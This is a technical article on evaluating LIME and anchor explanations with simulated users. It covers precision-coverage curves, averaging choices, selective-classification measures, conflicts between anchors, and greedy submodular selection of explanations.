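# Evaluating local explanation methods with simulated users: precision, coverage and the number of explanations shown

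## Local explanations and the simulated user

Many machine-learning models are too complex for a person to follow. A classifier made of 400 decision trees may predict that a person earns at most $50,000 a year, and nobody can find the reason by reading all 400 trees. Researchers often treat such a system as a *black-box model*, using only its inputs and outputs. A *local explanation* accounts for one prediction and should also hold for nearby or similar inputs. Methods that produce local explanations from inputs and outputs alone work on any classifier.

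People want explanations for different reasons, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction, finding errors and detecting unfair treatment. Being able to predict what the model will do with a new input helps with all of these. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, treat this ability as central to interpretability, because a person who feels sure what a model will do but is often wrong can hardly claim to understand it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model *simulatable* when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, still apply this criterion, counting an explanation as useful to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's behavior on held-out inputs (inputs set aside for the test).

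Such a test needs someone to make the predictions. Ribeiro and his co-authors ran studies with people, but they also used a low-cost substitute, the *simulated user*, which is a fixed rule or program that determines whether an explanation applies to a new input and, if it does, predicts the model's output from the explanation. They used it to compare two of their own methods, LIME and anchors. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts LIME, a local linear model, with anchors, a local rule, and notes that researchers still widely use anchors as a baseline.

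### How LIME fits a linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A LIME explanation is a sparse linear model (one with few nonzero weights) fitted to the black-box model's outputs around one input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, break the method into four steps:

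1. Make many perturbed copies of the explained input.
2. Run the black-box model on each copy and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the explained input.
4. Fit a simple model, here a linear one, to the weighted copies.

If f is the black-box model, x the explained input, g the linear model and π(z) the weight of a copy z, the fit minimizes

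Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies, subject to a limit on the number of nonzero weights. The original version first selects features with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then sets the remaining weights by least squares.

"Near" has no obvious meaning for a row of tabular data that mixes age, working hours and occupation, so the implementation details matter. The standard implementation divides each numerical feature into bins, four by default. For every perturbed copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin. The linear model uses yes-or-no features, such as whether the copy falls in the same age bin as the explained person. A user therefore reads something like "age between 28 and 37 raises the probability by this much", which is easier to use than a weight per year of age.

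### How an anchor differs

An *anchor* is an if-then rule that holds for the input being explained and under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the idea in *Nothing Else Matters* under the name aLIME. Their first example uses the adult data set, a standard collection of census-type records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model predicts that one person does not, and the anchor is "if Education ≤ High School, predict salary ≤ 50K." Under this rule, the prediction will almost always stay the same even if the person's age, occupation and marital status change.

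"Almost always" has an exact meaning. Let c be the rule and D the *perturbation distribution*, the distribution of altered inputs from which the method samples. The rule is an anchor for x if x satisfies it and

P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies c ) ≥ 1 − ε, with z drawn from D.

The number 1 − ε is the *target precision*, which the 2018 paper writes as τ. With ε = 0.05, the prediction must stay the same for at least 95% of the altered inputs. The 2016 method starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the condition that most raises estimated precision until the rule reaches the target. It estimates precision from samples, so the precision guarantee holds only with high probability.

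For tables, the method samples from D by taking whole rows from the data and changing only the features that the rule mentions. In the salary example, it takes a random person, sets their education to high school or below, and runs the model again. Some of the resulting rows are unrealistic because they keep the person's original occupation and working hours, whereas real people who left school early also tend to differ in those respects. The simulated user measures an anchor's precision on real people whom the method has never used, which can therefore differ from its precision under D.

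### Where an explanation applies

A user who has been given the education anchor can tell when it applies. If a new person has a college degree, the rule doesn't apply and the right answer is "I don't know". But the linear model in a LIME explanation gives a number for every row, including rows where that number is worthless, and the list of weights doesn't show which rows those are.

The 2018 paper gives a simple example from movie reviews. In the LIME explanation of a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" counts towards a positive prediction. A reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to count towards a positive prediction there too, even though LIME's explanations of the two sentences were each accurate near their own sentence. The corresponding anchors are the word pairs "not bad" and "not good", which a reader is unlikely to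 apply to the wrong sentence.

The weights π(z), which make the linear model local, fall off too gently to supply the missing boundary. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the default width of the weighting function for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg analyze the weighting formula exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features whose bin differs from that of the explained input and ν is the width. With the default width, a copy that matches in every bin gets a weight of 1, and a copy that matches in none still gets about 0.41, however many features there are. The fit therefore draws on the whole table and gives only mildly more weight to similar rows. Molnar calls the choice of neighborhood an unsolved problem for tabular data and shows a case in which changing the width reverses the sign of an effect. The best advice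 he offers is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

This result applies to LIME, and other linear explanations could do better. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) pair a sparse linear model with an explicit region, the set of inputs whose weighted sum equals that of the explained input. They also require the linear model to reproduce the black-box output exactly at the explained input. LIME has no such constraint, and in their experiments its output at that input systematically differed from the black box's.

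### Coverage and precision

The simulated user needs a way to decline to predict. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) provide a notation for this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which studies language models that explain their own answers. Let h(z) be what the user infers about input z from an explanation, with h(z) = ⊥ meaning "cannot infer". For an anchor, h(z) is the anchor's prediction when z satisfies the rule and ⊥ otherwise.

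A LIME explanation doesn't specify which inputs it applies to, so the researcher has to supply a rule. The 2016 anchor paper applies the explanation within a chosen distance of the explained input (the *distance threshold*, r). The 2018 paper simulates one user who applies it everywhere and another who applies it only when the linear model gives its predicted class a high enough probability (the *confidence threshold*). Any score for LIME therefore reflects both the explanation and the rule used with it.

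Over a held-out set T, the two measures are

coverage = (number of z in T with h(z) ≠ ⊥) / (number of z in T)

precision = (number of z in T with h(z) = f(z)) / (number of z in T with h(z) ≠ ⊥)

Suppose T holds 10,000 people and the education anchor applies to 4,000 of them. If the model predicts "≤ 50K" for 3,840 of those, coverage is 40% and precision is 96%.

The second formula compares against f(z), the model's output, and doesn't use true salaries. If 600 of the 4,000 people earn more than $50,000, the model is wrong about many of them, but the anchor's precision is still 96%. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines the equivalent task for people in the same way, as simulating the model's output, whatever the true output is. An anchor can even have high precision when it describes a mistake the model makes, and it is useful because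 it describes that mistake precisely. The 2016 anchor paper gives an example from a system that answers questions about a picture. If the question contains the word "What", the system answers "banana" about 95% of the time, even when the question is "What is the ground made of?"

Neither precision nor coverage means much alone. A rule that lists every feature of the explained person has perfect precision but applies to almost nobody else. A user who ignored all explanations and always answered "≤ 50K" would have full coverage, and their precision would equal the share of people for whom the model predicts "≤ 50K". That share can be high when most predictions fall in one class, so precision should be reported with the class balance.

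### Effort

The 2016 anchor paper names a third property, *effort*, which is the work of understanding an explanation or using it to make predictions. Simulated users are programs, so they cannot measure this effort, and rule length serves as a proxy. The 2016 method limits effort by searching for the shortest rule that reaches the target precision. Shorter rules also tend to apply to more inputs, so lower effort usually comes with higher coverage.

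Some predictions have no short anchor. The 2018 paper gives the example of a man whose predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 is 0.57, just above the decision threshold. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his age band, race, marital status and occupation. Few other people meet all nine, and few readers could keep them all in mind. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies that put the limit at about four or five interacting variables.

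Length is a less reliable measure of the user's effort when comparing different methods. A rule with five conditions takes five checks, but a LIME explanation with five weights also requires the user to add up the weights that apply. Counting terms treats the two as equal, which probably makes LIME look easier to use than it is.

### Three sets of data

In the simulated experiments of both anchor papers, the researchers split each data set in three. They train the black-box model on the training set, produce explanations for inputs in the validation set, and let the simulated user apply those explanations to the test set.

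The separation between the last two matters most, because an explanation usually reveals the model's prediction for its own input. An anchor contains the prediction, and a LIME explanation comes with a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies with human subjects that had used the same inputs for explanation and for testing, so participants could read off what they were supposed to infer. The separation also matters because the anchor method in the 2018 experiments samples rows from the validation set, and scoring on those rows would favor anchors that happen to fit them.

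### Why do without people

The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. Hase and Bansal paid 32 trained undergraduates $15 an hour to take part in person, and collected a little over 2,100 responses for five methods on two data sets. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for the effects of LIME and anchors reached roughly nine percentage points either side of the estimate. A simulated user applying 1,000 explanations to 1,000 test inputs makes a million predictions, at the cost of some computer time. Studies with people are also rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 (0.7%) that met their criteria for a human evaluation. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so the true share may be higher, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise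 it only to 7%.

People also disagree about what an explanation implies. When Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to infer a model's answers from its explanations, agreement between the annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.50 on one task and 0.27 on the other. A simulated user follows a fixed rule, so it always gives the same answer for the same explanation. The experiment still has some randomness because LIME samples its perturbed copies and can return a different explanation on a second run.

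The number of conditions may matter even more. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, observe that most user studies test a few methods, often chosen for popularity, at their default settings. Finding out how a method behaves as its parameters change takes dozens of settings, and recruiting a new group of people for each is not feasible. They use simulations to choose which explanations are worth showing to people, not to replace the human study. Doshi-Velez and Kim are stricter about the order, holding that tests without people are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of explanation.

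## Precision-coverage curves for a single explanation

In the smallest experiment, the simulated user sees one explanation (K = 1), and the experimenter varies how widely the user applies it. Each setting yields a coverage value and a precision value, and plotting these pairs gives a *precision-coverage curve*. Ribeiro and colleagues drew these curves for LIME and anchors in their 2016 anchor paper.

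### The 2016 experiment

The experiment used the adult data and a set of hospital records. The adult task has two classes. The hospital task has three: after an inpatient stay, a patient returns within 30 days, returns later or never returns. For each data set, the black-box model was a set of 400 gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. With the training, validation and test sets kept apart as before, the researchers took these steps:

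1. Choose one explanation from the validation set, either at random (*random pick*) or by *submodular pick*. With K = 1, submodular pick just takes the explanation that covers the most validation inputs.
2. Record the simulated user's coverage and precision on the test set.
3. Change the distance threshold r for LIME, or ε for anchors, and repeat.

Raising r leaves LIME's linear model unchanged but widens the region in which the user relies on it. Raising ε makes the anchor method return a different explanation, usually a shorter rule that applies to more inputs. LIME's curve therefore describes one explanation applied over increasingly large regions around the explained input, while the anchor curve describes a series of rules for that input.

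Ribeiro et al. reported the results as curves and a few sentences, without a table of values. Anchors had higher precision than LIME at every level of coverage. Submodular pick greatly increased coverage at the same precision. LIME did worst on the hospital data, which have more features, and the researchers attributed this to the way distance "degrades" in many dimensions.

A small calculation illustrates what they probably had in mind. Suppose distance is the number of features on which two patients differ, and any two patients differ on each feature with probability one half, independently. With 10 features, the average distance is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, a third of the average. With 100 features, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, a tenth of the average. Everyone is then about equally far from everyone else, so a small increase in r takes the user from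 covering almost nobody to covering almost everybody. An anchor avoids this problem because the user checks only the features in its rule.

Two data sets aren't enough to isolate this cause, though. The hospital task also has a third class, and a LIME explanation normally models the probability of one class. If that probability is low, a user can infer the other class when there are only two, but has to choose between the remaining two when there are three. The paper doesn't describe how its simulated user made this choice or which distance it used.

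The 2016 comparison may have favored anchors for other reasons too. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2018 that LIME did strictly worse with a distance threshold than with a confidence threshold, so some of the 2016 gap probably comes from the user's rule for applying LIME. They had also pointed out in 2016 that both data sets were tables and that both models behaved simply over much of the input space, which suits short rules.

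### An example with ten inputs

Suppose the test set has ten inputs, ordered by distance from the explained input, and raising r adds them one at a time. The LIME explanation correctly predicts the black-box model's output on the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 6th and 9th. The anchor method produces two rules for the same explained input. The two-condition anchor covers 4 inputs and is right on all 4, and the one-condition anchor covers 7 and is right on 6.

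| Inputs covered | LIME: number right | LIME: precision | Anchor: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | |
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | |
| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 | |
| 9 | 6 | 0.67 | |
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | |

On a plot of precision against coverage, LIME's curve starts at the top left and stays flat until coverage reaches 0.3. Precision then drops to 0.75, rises to 0.83 at coverage 0.6, and falls to 0.60 at the right-hand edge, with a small bump at coverage 0.9. The anchors appear as two points, both above LIME's curve.

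At a coverage of 0.4, the anchor has a precision of 1.00 and LIME has 0.75. At a coverage of 0.7, the anchor has 0.86 and LIME has 0.71. A user who requires a precision of at least 0.80 can cover seven inputs with the one-condition anchor and six with LIME.

Anchors have no points at coverages of 0.5 and 0.6 because no rule covers exactly five or six inputs. Joining the points on either side of this gap with a straight line would slightly overstate the anchors' precision. A user who tossed a coin to decide which of the two rules to apply would on average cover 5.5 inputs and get 5 right, a precision of 0.91, whereas the midpoint of the line is at 0.93.

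It is safer to adjust LIME's coverage to match the coverages that the anchors reach. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models that may decline to answer. Training a model to decline gives a single pair of coverage and error rate, while a threshold on confidence gives a whole curve. The study therefore sets the threshold so that both methods have the same coverage, and then compares their error rates.

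To cover more than seven of the ten inputs, the one-condition anchor must be shortened to the empty rule, which covers all ten and always predicts the explained input's class. The empty rule is right on at least the six inputs that the one-condition anchor gets right, so its precision is at least 0.60 and LIME can at best tie with it.

In general, though, LIME has its best chance of competing with anchors at high coverage. An anchor always predicts the same class. If the black-box model assigns that class to a share s of the test inputs, an anchor with coverage c can't have precision above s/c. With s = 0.6, an anchor that covers 80% of the inputs has a precision of at most 0.75. This limit doesn't apply to LIME's linear model, which can predict either class.

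### Dominance, crossings and rises

One method *dominates* another if its precision is at least as high at every coverage that both reach, and higher at some. The choice between them then doesn't depend on how much coverage the user wants, as long as both methods can reach it. In the ten-input example, anchors dominate LIME, as they did in the 2016 curves.

If the curves cross, the method with better precision depends on the coverage, so the choice depends on the user. Suppose the one-condition anchor had been right on only 4 of its 7 inputs, for a precision of 0.57. Anchors would still have higher precision at a coverage of 0.4, but LIME would have higher precision at 0.7. Someone who needs near-certainty should then use the two-condition anchor, and someone who has to make predictions for seven inputs in ten should use LIME.

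Classifiers that can reject inputs show the same pattern. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010) plotted accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, which is one minus coverage. In one test on synthetic gene-expression data, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate when it classified every input, and a random forest was 85% accurate. When each rejected half the inputs, the random forest was more accurate. Other pairs of classifiers were almost equally accurate at first and diverged as they rejected more inputs, so comparing them only at full coverage would have missed the difference.

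Their advice for reading such plots also applies here. A user who needs a certain precision can read across the plot at that height and choose the method with the most coverage. A user who needs a certain coverage can read up the plot at that point and choose the method with the highest precision. Ribeiro and his co-authors regard high precision as a precondition for a useful explanation, so the first reading is closer to their purpose.

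People often expect a precision-coverage curve to slope steadily downwards, because a local explanation should get worse further from its own input. The average can rise even so. If precision over k inputs is p, the next input changes it to

p + (h − p) / (k + 1),

where h is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct prediction raises precision whenever there has been an earlier mistake. LIME's curve in the example rises from 0.75 to 0.83 for this reason, with correct predictions on the 5th and 6th inputs following an error on the 4th.

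Dividing by k + 1 also makes precision fluctuate more at the left-hand end of the curve. The error on the 4th input lowers precision by 0.25, while the error on the 10th lowers it by only 0.07. A sharp early dip may therefore come from a single input and reflect sampling error as much as the explanation itself.

Precision would fall steadily as coverage grows only if the inputs were added in order of reliability. In Chow's classical theory of rejection, a classifier's error rate falls steadily as it rejects more inputs, but Nadeem and colleagues note that his optimal trade-off requires exact knowledge of the class probabilities. Distance from the explained input is a much rougher guide to reliability, because an unusual patient may be close to the explained one and still get a different prediction.

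Adding conditions to an anchor can also lower its precision. The method selects conditions for their precision on perturbed inputs, so an extra condition may exclude real inputs on which the shorter rule was right. If the second condition in the example had removed three correct predictions, precision would have dropped from 6/7 to 3/4.

### Averaging over many explanations

A curve for one explanation describes the area around one input, so researchers usually average over many explanations. In their 2018 experiments, Ribeiro and his co-authors calculated precision and coverage on the whole test set for each validation input's explanation, then took the mean. Pooling all the predictions and calculating precision once is equally natural but can give a different result.

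Suppose there are 100 test inputs and a method produces two explanations. The first covers 10 inputs and is right on all of them. The second covers 90 and is right on 63, a precision of 0.70. The mean precision per explanation is 0.85. The pooled precision is 73 out of 100, or 0.73.

Suppose a second method also produces two explanations, each covering 50 inputs and correct on 40 of them. Its precision is 0.80 whether averaged or pooled. Both methods have a mean coverage of 50%, but averaging gives the first method the higher precision (0.85 against 0.80), while pooling gives it to the second (0.80 against 0.73).

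The difference comes from the weights. Pooled precision is

Σ (coverage × precision) / Σ coverage,

summed over the explanations, so broad explanations count for more. The per-explanation mean says how reliable a randomly chosen explanation is. Pooling says how reliable a randomly chosen prediction is, which seems closer to the experience of someone who goes on using the explanations. Averaging also has a technical problem: an explanation that covers no test inputs has no precision at all (0 divided by 0), and the researcher has to decide whether to drop it. Very long anchors are the likeliest to cause this.

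A researcher averaging whole curves must also choose whether to average at a fixed parameter value or at a fixed coverage. *On Averaging ROC Curves* (Hogan and Adams, 2023) works through the equivalent problem for ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate. In the paper's illustration, one threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.12 on an easy data set and 0.45 on a hard one. Averaging at that threshold combines two quite different operating conditions, while averaging at a false positive rate of 0.12 requires a separate threshold for each data set.

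Hogan and Adams then simulated pairs of classifiers on 100 data sets. The classifiers in one pair looked the same when the researchers averaged at fixed false positive rates and different when they averaged at fixed thresholds. In another pair, the reverse happened. The two researchers conclude that the averaging method should match the way people will use the classifier.

For LIME, the same distance threshold r may cover 40% of the test set around a typical person and 1% around an unusual one. To average at fixed coverage is therefore to assume a user who would have to know to apply the unusual person's explanation at greater distances. Averaging at fixed r assumes that the user applies the same distance rule to every explanation, which suits the 2016 experiment better because it swept one r for all explanations.

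The same problem appears in recent applied work. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports the area under the curve separately for each of five test folds and plots a pooled curve for display. It warns that the area under the pooled curve can differ appreciably from the mean of the five areas, because pooling mixes confidence values from separate calibrations.

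### Classifiers that may abstain

Precision-coverage curves have a close relative in *selective classification*, the study of classifiers that may abstain. The idea goes back to Chow's work in 1957. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the *risk-coverage trade-off*. Their selective classifier has two parts: a classifier q, and a selection function a that equals 1 when the system accepts an input and 0 when it abstains. (They also allow random abstention.) Coverage is the expected value of a(X), and risk is the average loss on accepted inputs:

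risk = E[ ℓ(q(X), Y) · a(X) ] / E[ a(X) ].

If the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is one minus precision, except that risk is measured against the true label Y, while precision measures how well the simulated user predicts the black-box model's output.

Both explanation methods fit this definition. For LIME, q is the linear model's prediction and a equals 1 within distance r. For an anchor, q always predicts the same class and a is the rule, which determines where to make a prediction.

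The risk-coverage curve originally had a stronger meaning than it usually has now. El-Yaniv and Wiener plotted coverage against risk, and their curve marked the best trade-off that any learning algorithm could guarantee with high probability, from zero risk at one end to full coverage at the other. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used the term for the performance of a given classifier, with risk as a function of coverage. A precision-coverage curve is this later version flipped vertically, with precision in place of risk. The 2016 curves therefore show what LIME achieved with a distance threshold, and a better rule for applying the same linear model might achieve more.

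El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case in which a finite set of classifiers contains a perfect one and the system must never make an error. The best strategy in that case is to abstain unless every classifier that fits the training data gives the same answer. They point out that the usual method, putting a threshold on a confidence score, does not produce this strategy.

A selective classifier starts with a model that can classify everything, so its ideal is full coverage, at the right-hand end of the plot, but nobody expects one local explanation to cover the whole test set.

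### Summarizing a curve by its area

Researchers in selective classification often reduce the curve to one number, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it for N inputs by sorting them from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the first i for each i from 1 to N, and averaging the N error rates. Sorting by distance instead of confidence gives an area of 0.20 for the LIME explanation in the ten-input example.

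Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this area gives far too much weight to errors near the start. An error at position j enters every later error rate, so it adds

(1/N) · (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/N)

to the area. With ten inputs, an error at position 1 adds 0.293 and an error at position 10 adds 0.01. An explanation that is wrong only on the nearest input therefore has an area of 0.29, worse than the LIME explanation with its four errors, even though its precision at full coverage is 0.90 against 0.60.

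Their alternative, *generalized risk*, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, N, instead of by the number accepted. An error at position j then adds (N − j + 1)/N² to the area. The explanation with one error scores 0.10 and the one with four errors scores 0.15, which reverses their ranking.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, and changing the measure changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, AURC gave a better score to a system that was worse both at classifying and at ranking its own errors. The better system made 446 errors, but the four it was most confident about accounted for much of its worse AURC score. The highest-confidence errors of both systems involved ambiguous or mislabeled images.

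Mislabeled images are less of a problem with simulated users, because the target is whatever the black-box model outputs, but the weighting problem remains. The ratio of 29 to 1 is a by-product of the arithmetic, not a deliberate choice, although one could argue for a heavy penalty when a local explanation is wrong right beside its own input.

Any measure that depends only on the risk-coverage curve also weights all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage, and so the same area under the curve, while one makes much more serious mistakes. It also proves that area and utility can rank two systems in opposite orders.

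The area under the curve can also mislead a user who needs a particular coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that leads at coverages of 50–70% but falls behind at 80%, so despite its good area, it is the wrong choice for someone who needs 80%.

Another difficulty is that the curve may be incomplete at either end. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that the left-hand end may be missing because estimates can break down as coverage approaches zero. For anchors, the right-hand end is often missing too, so the researcher has to choose where to stop. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows that this choice can affect the result. It tested a yes-or-no signal of whether a language model's answer is reliable, which accepts 73.7% of the answers and can't rank the rest. The study calculated the area both over the full range and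 up to 73.7% coverage. For one combination of model and test set, the signal beat the simple alternatives only over the shorter range. Comparing LIME and anchors at the coverages that the anchors reach avoids the need to choose a range.

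## Showing the simulated user more explanations

One local explanation rarely covers much of the data. In Ribeiro and colleagues' 2018 experiments on the recidivism data, which tracks rearrests among people released from prison, the average anchor for a boosted-tree model covered 4.8% of the test set. A user needs several explanations to predict the model's behavior on more of the data, so the researchers also raised K, the number of explanations the simulated user sees.

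When the simulated user sees more than one explanation (K > 1), it can make a prediction whenever at least one of them applies, so coverage is the combined coverage of all the explanations shown.

If one anchor covers 40% of the test set and another covers 30%, their combined coverage depends on how much they overlap. Together they cover 70% if no input satisfies both, 60% if 10% of inputs satisfy both, and 40% if every input that satisfies the narrower rule also satisfies the broader one, in which case the narrower rule adds no coverage. The pair's precision isn't the average of the two precisions, because an input in the overlap counts only once. If the two anchors predict different classes, the user gets conflicting predictions for every input in the overlap.

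### When two explanations disagree

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, give an example from lending. One rule predicts that a customer aged 45 or under will get a loan, and another predicts that a customer earning 50K or less will not. A 30-year-old earning 40K meets the conditions of both rules, but the model gives only one output, so one of the rules is wrong about this customer.

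A simulated user needs a policy for cases where explanations disagree. It could abstain, which brings coverage below that of the union, or it could follow the rule that was more precise on the validation set. Neither anchor paper states which policy its simulated user followed. The choice probably matters more for LIME, because two LIME explanations of people with the same predicted salary can disagree about a third person, while two anchors that predict the same class cannot.

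Ribeiro and colleagues thought conflicts between anchors were possible but unlikely, because each anchor has high precision by construction and their method for choosing which anchors to show favors sets with little overlap. If a conflict did arise in real use, they would want to alert the user and suggest further investigation and perhaps a higher target precision.

The anchors' precision limits how often they can conflict. Where two anchors with different predictions overlap, at least one is wrong, so the overlap can't be larger than their combined errors. If each anchor covers 20% of inputs with 0.95 precision, each is wrong on 1% of inputs, and two can conflict on at most 2%. With ten of these anchors, conflicts can affect up to 10% of inputs. These limits assume that the anchors reach their target precision on real inputs, but the method estimates precision on perturbed ones.

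Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) counted the conflicts between anchors in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. They reproduced the 2018 setup on the adult, recidivism and loan data with four kinds of model, and generated anchors for the whole validation set. For every pair of anchors with different predictions, they checked whether some input could satisfy both, using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They found conflicting pairs in all twelve combinations of data and model, with shares ranging from 0.25% to 9.38%. The table gives the results for two of the models.

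| Data set | Boosted trees: anchors | Boosted trees: conflicting pairs | Logistic regression: anchors | Logistic regression: conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recidivism | 333 | 0.31% | 196 | 7.81% |
| Loans | 260 | 2.47% | 50 | 9.38% |
| Adult | 565 | 4.03% | 378 | 7.86% |

Even if only a small share of anchor pairs conflict, those conflicts can matter once a user sees several anchors. Ten anchors, five for each class, make 25 pairs with different predictions. If a researcher draws the anchors at random, the expected number of conflicting pairs is about 0.08 for boosted trees on the recidivism data, 1.0 for boosted trees on the adult data and 2.3 for logistic regression on the loan data.

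These figures overstate how often a user would encounter a conflict. The solver accepts any logically possible combination of values, even one no real person has, and a conflicting pair may overlap on very few inputs. But the figures also cover all validation anchors, not just the ones a user would be shown. A good selection method favors broad anchors, which usually have few conditions. Two rules with few conditions are less likely to require incompatible values of the same feature, so more of the selected pairs could conflict in principle, even if they overlap little on the validation data.

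Siala and colleagues also noticed that more accurate models tended to have fewer conflicts, and suggested that the quality of anchors depends on that of the model. Rule length may be part of the reason. Logistic regression is a simple model, and if its anchors are shorter on average, they have fewer chances to contradict each other.

A better algorithm can't always remove the conflicts. In 2023, Amgoud and colleagues studied rules that make no mistakes on a sample of inputs but would make at least one if any condition were dropped. They proved that no method based on such rules can always explain every sampled input and avoid conflicts.

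For example, suppose a model diagnoses three patients from three symptoms. It predicts flu for the patient with only a fever, measles for the patient with only a rash, and a cold for the patient with only a cough. The flu prediction has exactly two minimal rules, "if fever, predict flu" and "if no rash and no cough, predict flu", and the other predictions have equivalent pairs. Any two one-condition rules conflict because a new patient could have both symptoms. Any two two-condition rules also conflict because a patient with no symptoms satisfies both. If we choose one rule for each patient, at least two of the three rules will be of the same kind and therefore conflict.

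*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) shows that a method can explain every input without conflicts if it allows longer rules, with conditions that the sample doesn't strictly require. In the example above, rules that list all three symptoms never conflict, but each applies to only one combination of symptoms, which lowers coverage. Conflicts also disappear if a method checks its rules against every possible input and accepts no errors. Anchors with a target precision of 0.95 allow some errors, so they could still conflict even after a complete check.

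### Random pick and submodular pick

With 1,000 anchors to choose from, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. Random pick takes ten without looking at what they cover. Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced for LIME and later adapted to anchors, builds the set greedily. For anchors, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each remaining anchor, count the validation inputs it covers that the set doesn't cover yet.
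3. Add the anchor with the highest count.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set has K anchors.

Choosing ten anchors from 1,000 this way takes just under 10,000 counts. It works well because coverage has diminishing returns. Let C(S) be the number of validation inputs that a set S covers, and let T be a larger set that contains all of S. For any further anchor a,

C(T ∪ {a}) − C(T) ≤ C(S ∪ {a}) − C(S).

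T covers everything that S covers, so anything new to T must also be new to S. An anchor's contribution can therefore shrink as the set grows, but never increase. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, which gives the method its name.

Finding the best K anchors is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The greedy method, however, always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible set covers. The proof is short. Suppose the best set of K anchors covers M inputs and the greedy set currently covers C. Together, the K anchors in the best set cover at least M − C inputs that the greedy set has missed, so at least one of them would add (M − C)/K or more. The greedy method takes the largest addition available, so it closes at least 1/K of the gap at every step. After K steps, the remaining gap is at most

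(1 − 1/K)^K · M ≤ M/e.

The guarantee is a little better for small K, at 75% for K = 2 and 65% for K = 10. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e in general.

The greedy method can cover fewer inputs than the best set of anchors. In an example with eight inputs, one anchor covers inputs 1 to 4, another covers 5 to 8, and a third covers 3 to 6. Each covers four inputs, so the greedy method may start with the third. Either remaining anchor then adds only two new inputs, for a total of six. The best pair covers all eight, so the greedy method reaches 75% of the best possible coverage, which is the guaranteed minimum for K = 2.

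*The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a 2015 blog post, describes a shortcut that diminishing returns also allow. An anchor that would have added 30 inputs in an earlier round can add at most 30 now. If the program recounts the most promising anchor and finds that it still adds 35, it can skip every anchor whose last count was below 35. The shortcut doesn't speed up the worst case, but in practice it is usually much faster.

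The guarantee applies to coverage of the validation set, not to precision, and is relative to the best set that could be chosen from the available anchors. If every anchor is narrow, 63% of the best coverage may still be very little.

### Covering features or covering inputs

The original version of submodular pick for LIME doesn't count inputs at all. Because a LIME explanation doesn't specify where it applies, Ribeiro and colleagues used the features it mentions. Let w_ij be the weight of feature j in the explanation of input i. For text, they defined the importance of a feature as

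I_j = √( Σ_i |w_ij| ),

summed over all the explanations, so a word that matters in many documents gets a high score. The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. This function also has diminishing returns, so the same greedy method and the same guarantee apply.

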